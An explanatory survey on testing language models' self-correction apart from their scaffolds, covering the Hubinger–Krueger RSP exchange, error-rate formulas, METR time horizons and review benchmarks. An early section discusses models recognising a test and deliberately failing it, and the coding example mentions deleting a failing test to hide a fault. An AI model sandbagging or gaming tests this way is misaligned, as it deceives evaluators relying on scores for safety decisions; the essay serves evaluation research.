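# Testing a language model's ability to correct its own errors apart from its scaffolding

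## The proposal to test error correction directly

A large language model is a program that takes in and produces text. By itself it can answer a question or write code, but it cannot open a file, run the code it has written or recall an earlier session. Developers add these abilities with a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, passes its requests to tools, keeps its notes, retries failed steps and decides when to stop. A model running inside a scaffold is an agent. Much of the literature calls the scaffold a "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* draws a slight distinction between the two words, but repeats the common shorthand that an agent is a model plus a harness.

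Testers usually evaluate agents end to end by giving the model and scaffold a task together and scoring whether they complete it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its engineering guidance that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness (scaffold) and the model working together. The score depends on the final state of the environment. For example, if a flight-booking agent reports a booking, the scorer checks the database for a reservation.

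The scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. Suppose a coding agent is changing how a program reads dates, and its edit to one function breaks a test in the billing module. If the scaffold runs every test after each edit and pastes any failure into the model's next prompt, the model is very unlikely to miss it. If the scaffold only provides a command for running tests, the model must choose to use it. Without such a command, the model would have to find the fault by rereading its own edit. An end-to-end evaluation could give the same model quite different success rates in these three cases.

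Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance in a test, using methods such as better prompts, extra training and better scaffolds. A test with poor elicitation understates what the model can do. This is a more serious problem when a developer relies on the score to decide whether a model is safe to release than when the score is only used to rank models.

### The exchange of November 2023

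Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its safety policy, defended such score-based decisions in *RSPs are pauses done right*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2023 (evhub, 2023). A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a developer's commitment tied to capability tests. It sets out what level of capability the developer can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would have to stop deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. The policy depends on the tests, and Hubinger claimed that with fine-tuning (further training of the model, here on the task under test) and careful engineering, capability evaluations "can be done reliably and robustly".

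Hubinger's reasons come from his earlier post, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, which defines a capabilities evaluation as a test of whether a model could do some task if it were trying to. The post addresses the risk that a model fails on purpose. A model that recognises a test can deliberately fail it, but this is much harder if the evaluator first trains the model on examples of the same task. To resist that training, the model would have to manipulate its own learning process, which Hubinger thought unlikely until models were well into the superhuman range. Reinforcement learning is less secure, because a model could avoid ever trying the action that would earn the reward. The argument is about models that hide abilities they already have, so it doesn't cover abilities that appear only when someone later gives the model better scaffolding.

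David Krueger, an AI researcher, focused on that gap in a comment of 22 November. He wrote that new elicitation techniques arrive frequently and unpredictably, citing chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its reasoning). He added that a system could be much more capable than any one model inside it, as tool use and coding suggested. Evaluators have privileged access that lets them fine-tune a model or look at its internals, but Krueger doubted that this would be enough against "the entire world's ingenuity". He thought it would take years of research just to find out how far the original claim was true.

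A later paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), takes a similar view. It describes the evaluations of the time as extremely likely to overlook important threats or under-elicit capabilities. It acknowledges that fine-tuning could give evaluators an advantage over malicious users, but only while the model's weights stay secure.

Hubinger answered within a few hours. He called Krueger's a very good point, said that his own statement had probably been too strong, and agreed that evaluators need to use the best scaffolding they have. His sense was still that the problem was "not that bad", and he gave three reasons:

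- Gains from scaffolding did not seem generally large at the time, especially next to the gains from scaling up models. Chain-of-thought, he wrote, was not much help on most tasks.
- Evaluators can test "pretty directly" for the abilities that would make scaffolding much better, "like the model being able to correct its own errors". They therefore need not rely only on end-to-end tests of the whole system.
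- The problem mostly concerns large-scale deployment. A developer could keep its largest model in-house for alignment research, or give it only to a few partners whose scaffolding it can evaluate directly.

He thought the deployment point was probably the most important, because it showed how a scaling policy could address the concern. A developer could set a threshold for self-correction. Once a model passed it, the developer would deploy the model only in settings where the developer could evaluate the relevant scaffolding in advance.

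The idea of testing error correction directly appears in one sentence of a forum comment, with no test design or data. The threshold also requires less of such a test than that sentence might suggest. After a high score, the evaluator would return to end-to-end testing of the scaffolds in use, so a false alarm would cause some extra work and delay. The dangerous result is a low score for a model that a good scaffold would improve greatly. The judgement that scaffolding brings small gains was about the systems of 2023, and it needs checking again with each generation of models and scaffolds.

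The original post also assumes that "most potentially dangerous capabilities should be highly correlated", so measuring any of them should be enough. Hubinger added that researchers could test the correlation and change their approach if it did not hold. He did not say whether self-correction is one of these correlated capabilities. If self-correction improves along with the others, testing it separately would add little to a general capability score. If it does not, the separate test would be informative, but general scores would be a poor guide to how well a model will work inside a scaffold.

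One recent result points towards the second case. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer. The model Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of tasks on a related benchmark from a clean start. When it was put back into its own failed runs after the decisive mistake, without any warning, it detected at most 18.5% of the errors. Part of the gap comes from how the cases were selected. The benchmark takes its errors from failed runs and defines the decisive mistake as one the agent did not undo, so it excludes mistakes that Kimi-K3 corrected on the way to success.

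### Four claims inside the proposal

For direct testing to make capability evaluation more tractable, four separate things have to hold:

1. An evaluator can measure self-correction without a full scaffold.
2. Self-correction is stable enough across tasks and prompts to count as one ability.
3. A model's self-correction score predicts what better scaffolding would add.
4. Measuring self-correction costs less than testing whole systems.

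An experimenter can try to measure the ability in isolation in several ways. One is to show a model its own answer and ask for a review. Another is to plant an error in the model's work and see what it does next. For agents, the experimenter can save a checkpoint (the history so far and the state of the environment) just after a mistake and restart from there. *UndoBench* (2026) aims to separate recovery from competence at the task by injecting exactly one fault into each run of a tool-using agent. Some of these faults are lost acknowledgements, where an operation succeeds but the confirmation never arrives, and an agent that tries again may perform the operation twice. Lost acknowledgements come from the environment, though, and an agent might handle them well while missing its own bad decisions. The test suite is also small, with 12 independent clusters of tasks.

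Evaluators can rarely remove an agent's whole scaffold, because a model without tools cannot run a test or reopen a page. They can realistically aim for a minimal scaffold, or one that stays fixed while the models change. Even then, the model's contribution is hard to separate from the scaffold's. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines self-recovery as an agent resolving an error through its own later reasoning and actions, including its built-in retry and reflection mechanisms. The paper's recovery figures therefore describe a model together with a particular scaffold.

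A fairly simple way to check whether self-correction is one ability is to see whether models keep roughly the same ranking when the material changes from arithmetic to code to web browsing, or when the instructions are reworded. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. Models prompted to reason in discrete, complete steps located their own errors more reliably than they did in ordinary free-running reasoning, so the measured ability depends on the prompt. Krueger's objection therefore applies to the isolated test as well, since an evaluator may not have found the format that brings out a model's best self-correction.

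The proposal depends mainly on the claim that self-correction scores predict how much a model gains from better scaffolding, and even the direction of that relationship isn't obvious. A model that can use a failed test to fix its work will benefit from a scaffold that runs tests. But a scaffold can also substitute for the ability. For example, it might draw ten independent attempts from the model, run the tests on each, and keep one that passes. No attempt corrects another, so a model that is very bad at reviewing its own work might still gain a great deal. To support the claim, an experiment would have to measure self-correction in a range of models, improve their scaffolds, and show that the self-correction scores predicted the gains better than the models' general ability did.

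The effort a test requires is harder to judge in advance. A review prompt takes little effort, but realistic tests take more. Hu and colleagues had to run six agents through long workflows to collect 619 failures to restart from, and human annotators then checked the cases. Later users of the benchmark do not have to repeat that work, as long as the errors of 2026 models remain representative of those newer models make.

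### What correcting an error involves

All four claims depend on a shared definition of self-correction, which here means a model noticing and repairing an error in its own earlier output or actions. In the coding agent example, the model has to notice that something is wrong and trace the failing billing test to a fault in the date function. It then has to repair the function, because deleting the test would remove the failure from the report but leave the program broken. It also has to preserve the repair, so that an edit twenty steps later does not bring the fault back.

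An agent can repair an error without any visible sign of having noticed it. Duan and colleagues recorded the start of each error, its recognition and its repair separately. Of 725 errors that agents recovered from, 172 showed no identifiable moment of recognition. In the paper's example, an agent keeps switching between two product pages although it already has the information it needs, then picks the right product without any recorded diagnosis. The annotators treated an error that returned after a verified repair as a new event. That is a reasonable rule for counting, but an agent that fixes the same fault three times is counted as recovering three times, so a tester who cares about lasting repairs has to look at the recurrences too.

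Noticing an error does not guarantee a repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 school mathematics problems each and studied the 346 wrong answers. GPT-3.5 identified 81.5% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected only 26.8% when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku identified 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. These results are suggestive, but the identification rates need careful interpretation because Li asked the models to judge only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have had a perfect score.

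Researchers disagree about how much it helps to tell a model where its error is. In an early study, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to find logical mistakes but did better on all five reasoning tasks when given the true location. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. A model told only that its answer was wrong corrected 16.9% of cases, and hints from an automatic error detector raised this to 19.9%. In Li's experiment, the hints came from the models themselves and cut the correction rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku by about half. Li writes in the summary that hints hurt all three models, but in the results table DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, too few cases to show much either way. The models, tasks and quality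 of the hints differed between these studies. The weakest part of self-correction probably also varies with the model and task, in which case a single score would hide the part that a scaffold most needs to make up for.

The correction rate also needs to be reported with the false-revision rate. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers or steps that a model later makes right, and the false-revision rate is the share of right ones that it later makes wrong. If a model starts with 90 right answers out of 100 and has a correction rate of 30% and a false-revision rate of 5%, it will on average fix 3 answers and spoil 4.5, lowering its total to 88.5.

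The remaining distinction is what the model knows when it starts to review. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) uses the term "intrinsic self-correction" for correction without external or human feedback. External feedback is information from outside the model about whether its work is right, such as a failed test, a tool's error message or a person's comment. Telling a model that its answer is wrong is also external feedback, and it means the model no longer has to notice the error itself. Samanta and colleagues report their headline gain of 20–40% for this easier setting, where an oracle (a checker with access to the truth) had already confirmed that the reasoning was wrong.

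Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed work up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence of successful intrinsic self-correction by prompting in general tasks. Correction worked well where reliable external feedback was available. A later benchmark, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), is more favourable and reports significant gains from both intrinsic and external correction, with steadier gains from external correction. External correction is more relevant to the coding agent, because the scaffold gives the agent test results as feedback. But the evaluator then has to decide how much feedback to supply, which is itself a decision about the scaffold.

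Kamoi and colleagues add that a fair test of self-correction must start from the best first answer the model can give with the information it will have during review. If a model can search the web only while revising, some of the errors it corrects are ones it would have avoided by searching before it first answered. Counting those corrections overstates the model's ability to correct itself.

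## How error correction should affect success on long tasks

An agent on a long task has many chances to go wrong, so even errors that are rare at each step can spoil most attempts unless something repairs them. This is the main reason to expect self-correction to matter more inside a scaffold, which can keep a model working for hundreds of steps, than in a single answer. The short calculation below illustrates this with invented error rates.

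Suppose a task has n steps and the agent must get all of them right. On each step it makes an error with probability e, then reviews the step once. The review repairs a wrong step with probability c (the correction rate) and spoils a right one with probability f (the false-revision rate). A step therefore ends up wrong if the agent makes an error and misses it, which has probability e(1 − c), or if it gets the step right and then spoils it, which has probability (1 − e)f. The chance that a step fails is the sum:

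q = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If the steps are independent, the agent completes all n of them with probability (1 − q)^n. Success falls to 50% at a length of ln(0.5)/ln(1 − q), or about 0.69/q steps when q is small. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same expression for a model that never corrects itself. With an error rate of 2% per step, the results are:

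| Correction rate (c) | False-revision rate (f) | Chance that a step fails (q) | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.2% | 82% | 346 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.18% | 31% | 58 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.98% | 14% | 35 steps |

When f is zero, halving the share of errors that the agent leaves uncorrected doubles the 50% length. Raising c from 0.90 to 0.95 increases this length from 346 steps to about 693, while raising it from 0 to 0.05 adds about two steps.

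This makes it harder to use an isolated test to predict how long a model can work. If a model corrects 90 of 100 test errors, the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from about 83% to 94%, which corresponds in the formula to lengths of roughly 200 to 600 steps. The test may therefore be precise enough to rank models but much too coarse for this prediction.

### Why the correction rate can mislead

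A false-revision rate of 1% cuts the 50% length at c = 0.9 from 346 steps to 58. At that rate, even perfect correction would raise it only to about 70. The effect is this large because 98 of every 100 steps are already right before the review, and a false revision can make any of them wrong.

Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that a review helps only when c is greater than f multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of the work that was right before the review. This multiplier is 3 when p is 75%, 19 at 95%, and 49 at the 98% used here. At 98%, no correction rate can make up for a false-revision rate above about 2%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly. A review prompt that raises scores on hard test questions could therefore lower them on the mostly easy steps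 of a long task.

Reviewing each step repeatedly doesn't avoid this. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if each review uses only the latest answer and the rates c and f stay fixed, accuracy approaches a ceiling of c/(c + f). With c = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the ceiling is 98.9%, and one review already raises step accuracy to 98.8%.

The two rates may also change with the setting. Reitich argues that they describe a particular operation on a particular set of tasks, not fixed properties of a model. In one of the paper's experiments, supplying extra material from another model more than tripled the number of working programs that a revision broke. An evaluator who measures c on arithmetic therefore can't assume that the same value applies to a coding agent. Suppose a test finds c = 0.9, but half the errors in the real task are ones the model corrects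 only half the time. The true average is then 0.7, and the 50% length is 115 steps instead of 346.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula also assumes that one error does not make another more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires very little skill. They gave each model a list of common words with a number beside each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first.

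To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the chat history to make a chosen share of the earlier answers wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history, did worse when it contained errors. The researchers call this effect "self-conditioning". Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where they reason before answering, did not show it even when every earlier answer was wrong. The effect may therefore be much weaker in current reasoning models, though this comparison covers only one model family.

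Self-conditioning affects the success rate only if the agent can recover from errors. If any single error is fatal, the task has already failed by the time self-conditioning begins. Suppose an agent has c = 0.9 and f = 0, and its first error, even if repaired, stays in its history and doubles its error rate from then on. Its chance of completing 100 steps falls from 82% to 74%. A scaffold might prevent some of this loss by removing the faulty exchange from the history. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning, but prompting the models to verify their own answers did not fully solve it.

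A follow-up paper, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), ran Qwen3-8B without thinking mode on a 400-step record-keeping task and scored each part of the work separately. Across 20 runs, the model never miscounted the records, but its rate of first errors in recognising repeated records rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. Some of that rise came from the task, because the repeats that required the longest memory could only occur late. A rising error rate can therefore mean that the steps have become harder, even if no error has caused another.

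Serval then altered one of the model's own past answers to make its count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. The model is small and the task is artificial, but the result shows how a scaffold that keeps the count could make up for a complete failure to self-correct.

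Dependence between errors can also make the formula too pessimistic. If half of all runs go perfectly and the other half have a 2% chance of failure per step, the average failure rate is 1% per step, but 57% of runs complete 100 steps, compared with 37% if every run had the average rate. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes something similar in tests where agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that collapse into a loop from which it rarely recovers. *World Model Science* (2026) also reports that agents' errors are correlated over time and form cascades of limited size. Chen and colleagues seem right to call independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

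### Late and impossible repairs

The formula assumes that the agent repairs an error before it takes the next step. A real coding agent may discover the fault in its date function only after it has built other code on top. Suppose each repair means redoing ten steps, and the redone steps carry the same risks as the originals. At c = 0.9 and f = 0, a 100-step task then takes about 122 steps on average, and success falls from 82% to roughly 78%. This loss is fairly modest, but it grows quickly with the delay. If each repair meant redoing about 56 steps, repairs would on average add one new step of work for every step the agent completed.

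Frequent checks are therefore more valuable on longer tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) contrasts them with voting among several complete programs, a common method in coding systems. The paper argues that how finely the system divides the work for error correction is critical for tasks with thousands or millions of dependent steps.

An agent also can't reverse some mistakes, such as an email it has already sent. If one error in five is irreversible, c cannot rise above 0.8, which limits the 50% length to about 173 steps however good the model is at noticing its errors.

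### The constant-failure-rate hypothesis

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has published data that allow a rough comparison with the formula. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports how agents performed on 170 tasks and how long skilled people needed for them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. It resembles the 50% length in the table, but is measured in human minutes instead of steps.

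Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per human minute fitted these data about as well as METR's own curve. If so, each agent has a half-life, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. People's success fell more slowly. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would predict 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

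Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that the agent must get every one right, and that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The conclusion about recovery is weaker than it looks, because success in the formula above declines exponentially at every value of c. If an agent promptly repairs 90% of its errors, its success curve has the same shape as if it repaired none, but stretches over longer tasks. A constant failure rate is therefore compatible with very good self-correction.

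Ord abandoned the hypothesis in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data using a curve that lets the failure rate change over time. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that the curve's shape parameter was below 1 for every model, which would mean that the failure rate falls during a task. The parameter was around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. It had barely changed as models improved, and nearly all the progress came from a lower failure rate throughout the task. The lower human value could reflect better error correction.

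Ord had already raised a problem with that reading in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and mixing them can make the failure rate appear to decline even when it is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks have a failure rate of 0.2% per step and the other half 5%. Average success is 41% at 100 steps. If all tasks shared one constant rate, average success would fall to 17% at 200 steps, but it only falls to 34%, because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks.

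Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that no success curve of the kind fitted to METR's data, however precise, can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Zhao instead uses repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does. If the rate falls during a task, the chance that both one-hour runs succeed should be lower than the chance that the two-hour run does, because the two runs go through the risky early part twice.

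Zhao found no model for which the repeated runs clearly indicated a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the runs were evidence against a constant or falling rate. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest models gave the same result on the full set of tasks, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human attempts. The analysis also assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. The data would look the same if longer tasks were instead harder for agents than their human times suggest.

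The shape of METR's curves is thus poor evidence for or against self-correction. Zhao suggests repeatedly running the same task at several lengths, with injected errors, to separate the effects of recovery from those of differences between tasks. That would be a more direct test of the kind Hubinger had in mind.

### METR's explanation of longer horizons

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They write that the increase seems to come mainly from "greater reliability, ability to adapt to mistakes, logical reasoning, and capacity for tool use". If so, better self-correction has already helped raise one of the main measures of agents' progress.

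For their evidence about mistakes, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by the later model o1. Repeating a failed action was the main problem in 12 of the GPT-4 runs but only 2 of the o1 runs, a large difference even in such a small sample, which fits the claim that o1 adapts better. But giving up too early rose from 8 runs to 16, and an agent that stops repeating a failed action may not have found one that works. They also note that o1's failures were on harder tasks. Because they read only failed runs, the comparison gives no correction rate, and they did not estimate how much of the growth in horizons came from adapting to mistakes. Their explanation is plausible, but it is a qualitative judgement about two models.

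### What the formula predicts about scaffolds

For the third claim, the formula gives good reason to expect a link between self-correction and the gains from scaffolding, but the link could run in either direction. If a scaffold extends an agent's work from 100 steps to 300 and there are no false revisions, an agent with c = 0.9 would still succeed 55% of the time and one with c = 0.5 only 5% of the time, so the better self-corrector benefits more. If a scaffold instead runs tests after every edit, and this raises every model's correction rate to 0.9, a model that started at 0.5 can work five times as long and one that started at 0.8 only twice as long, so a lower score on the isolated test would go with a larger gain.

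An evaluator would therefore need to know both the model's score and which kind of scaffold people are likely to build. The evaluator also can't tell from the formula how strong the link is in real systems, because that depends on error, correction and false-revision rates that METR's success curves don't show. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers and found no controlled comparison that settles how much of an agent's ability to complete long tasks comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

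## Experiments that ask a model to review its own answer

The oldest isolated test of self-correction requires only prompts and a set of questions with known answers. The experimenter has the model answer every question, then review each answer and describe any problems. The experimenter then asks each question again with the criticism in the model's context, and compares accuracy before and after the review. Some experimenters repeat the cycle, and others skip the written criticism and ask directly for a revised answer. Of the tests that fit Hubinger's description, this is probably the easiest to set up because it requires no tools or environment.

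### The early results

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois ran this test on four models from 2023. Every model scored lower on every question set after two rounds of review. GPT-3.5's score fell only slightly on school mathematics, from 75.9% to 74.7%, but dropped from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on the mathematics questions, and Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Some of the other drops are too small to mean much, such as GPT-4 Turbo's loss of three questions out of 200.

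Earlier studies had reported gains on the same question sets, but after each round they checked the answer against the key and asked for another review only if it was wrong. When the researchers applied this rule, GPT-3.5's score on everyday-knowledge questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. The rule never sends a right answer back for review, so the false-revision rate is zero whatever the model does. It also gives the model more tries at the questions it has missed. The everyday-knowledge questions have five options each, so a program that picked an untried option at random in each of two rounds would fix half the wrong answers and reach about 88%.

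Even a real gain from reviewing might come from the extra computation rather than the review itself. One experiment compared having three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers with taking a majority vote over independent answers. With nine answers per question in both cases, accuracy on school mathematics was 83.0% with mutual criticism and 88.2% with the vote.

The wording of the review prompt also affected the scores. After one round of review, Llama 2 scored 43.5% in mathematics with one prompt and 58.0% with another. The second prompt did worse on everyday knowledge, scoring 24.0% against 37.5% for the first, so an evaluator who chose a prompt by its mathematics score would have chosen the wrong one for that subject.

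### What makes a test fair

Kamoi and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about self-correction came from researchers asking different questions under one name. They separate three:

1. Can a model improve its best possible first answer using only its own abilities?
2. Can it improve its best possible first answer with the help of outside information?
3. Is the final answer better than other methods would produce?

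Hubinger's proposal depends mainly on the first two. The third matters to someone choosing a method for a product, and it requires comparing the method with alternatives that use a similar amount of compute, such as majority voting.

The survey then sorts experiments by whether they could answer these questions. It calls a design unrealistic if it uses information that nobody would have in practice, such as the answer key. A realistic design is fair if it starts from the model's best possible first answer, and otherwise unfair. Running a program and showing the model the result is fair, because the model can't easily get that result before it writes the program. An unfair design can still answer the third question, since a user may not care where an improvement came from.

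The most common form of unfairness is a weak first prompt. The DeepMind researchers found a clear example in earlier work on a method called Self-Refine, where the model had to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that every concept had to appear, but the review prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. In the original study, review raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%. When the researchers put the requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% in its first answer, and the same review lowered this to 75.1%. The original gain therefore came largely from the clearer instruction. Kamoi and colleagues found other first prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels, while those in the review prompts had correct ones.

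Their survey allows for exceptions. A model asked to name several politicians born in New York, for example, can check each name separately, which is easier than producing the list. In most other tasks, they consider judging the answer the bottleneck, so they recommend that researchers measure error detection directly as well as the final score.

### Why the change in accuracy is a poor measure

The simplest version of the test reports one number, the change in accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, split it into the share of right answers that a model keeps and the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The second is the correction rate, c, and the first is one minus the false-revision rate, f. If a share p of the first answers is right, accuracy after the review is:

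p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

The change in a model's accuracy after it reviews its answers depends on its starting accuracy, even if it keeps right answers and fixes wrong ones at the same rates. An evaluator who looks only at the change could therefore mistake a difference in starting accuracy for a difference in the ability to correct errors. For example, a model might keep 95% of its right answers and fix 20% of its wrong ones. On questions where it starts at 80% accuracy, it keeps 76 right answers per 100 questions and fixes 4 wrong ones, so its accuracy stays at 80%. On harder questions where it starts at 40%, it keeps 38 and fixes 12, which raises its accuracy to 50%.

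Yang and colleagues measured both rates in eleven models. For the review, they simply asked the question again. The table gives some of their results in percent. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions.

| Model and question set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed |
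|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.0 | 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 82.4 | 82.3 | 99.1 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 62.2 | 64.0 | 94.9 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | 84.3 | 82.3 | 88.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, BoolQ | 68.5 | 70.3 | 75.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen-Max, BoolQ | 71.3 | 73.6 | 98.2 | 12.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo fixed half of its wrong answers on MMLU, but its accuracy still fell by two points because it also changed right answers to wrong ones. On BoolQ, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-Max gained about the same accuracy, but GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed nearly five times as large a share of its errors. A scaffold that protected right answers, for instance by running a reliable test before accepting any revision, would therefore help GPT-3.5 Turbo far more than Qwen-Max, which the change in accuracy alone doesn't show.

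These figures also provide a rough check on whether self-correction is one ability. Ranking the eleven models by correction rate on each question set gives rank correlations of about 0.59 to 0.76 between the sets, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The rankings are therefore somewhat stable, but two models can still switch places by a wide margin. Llama 3 8B fixed almost twice as large a share of its errors as GPT-4 Turbo did on GSM8K, but about a quarter as large a share on MMLU.

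Part of what is stable may be only a model's willingness to change its answers. On MMLU and BoolQ, models that fixed more wrong answers also tended to spoil more right ones (rank correlations of about 0.9), although the link was much weaker on GSM8K. The prompt can also shift this willingness. Yang and colleagues tried prompts on Llama 3 8B that urged it either to trust its answers or to look for faults. Averaged over the three datasets, the correction rate rose from 14.6% with the trusting prompt to 48.7% with the critical one, while the share of right answers kept fell from 96.2% to 67.8%. Neither prompt gives the model's true correction rate, so it would be more informative to run several prompts and report how many right answers the model loses at each correction rate.

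### Larger benchmarks

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* presents CorrectBench, a benchmark that tests eleven correction methods on a mix of older and reasoning models. The largest gains came on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. On everyday knowledge, the same method added about one point. The GPQA gain calls for caution because the questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%, yet several models started below 11%. Unless the researchers removed the options, the first prompt or the scoring was probably at fault, the weakness Kamoi and colleagues warned about.

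CorrectBench also reports both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, it fixed 31.6% of its wrong GPQA answers and spoiled 8.1% of its right ones. At those rates, a model that started at 32%, Claude's initial score, would rise to about 51%, while one that started at 80% would gain nothing. CorrectBench concludes that such methods add little to reasoning models, but this rests mainly on DeepSeek-V3, which already had high initial scores on most test sets. Another reasoning model, QwQ, improved on most of the test sets.

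Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) moved the test away from short answers in *RefineBench*. Its 1,000 problems cover eleven fields, including law and the humanities, and each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements. GPT-4.1 marks each answer, which counts as correct only if it meets every requirement. The researchers gave 34 models up to five turns, either with no guidance or with a list of the requirements the previous answer had not met.

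| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no guidance | Fifth turn, told what failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that strong models can revise but fail to identify what needs revising. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when they showed it the whole checklist from the second turn on, without marking which items it had failed. When they gave models feedback on half of the items, the models addressed those and made little progress on the rest.

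Part of the gap probably has nothing to do with noticing errors. The feedback came from the grader's own checklist, so the model learned from it what the grader wanted as well as where the answer fell short. A model may have written a reasonable essay and left out a point that only the checklist called for. Showing the model the checklist before its first answer, then measuring how much a review adds, would separate these effects. The all-or-nothing score could also hide progress on individual requirements. For a scaffold builder, though, the result is encouraging whatever its cause, because a scaffold able to supply specific criticism could raise a 19% success rate to 98%.

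Even good feedback does not always enable a model to correct its errors. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had one model attempt a problem, a second model with access to the correct answer write targeted feedback, and the first model try again. Even Claude 3.7 with extended thinking failed to solve some problems that it should have been able to solve with such help. More varied sampling and instructions to reject earlier wrong answers helped, but the models still solved fewer problems than they should have. These problems had definite answers that the model had to derive, whereas fixing a failed item on an essay checklist may only require adding a paragraph. A test of self-correction for use in a scaffold should therefore include feedback that identifies an error but leaves the model to work out most of the repair.

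### Tasks where review helps

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks where they had reason to expect self-review to help. One was the satisfiability problem, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a long logical formula is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula clause by clause. Review without outside information raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. Claude Haiku fixed about 74% of its wrong answers and made none of its correct answers wrong.

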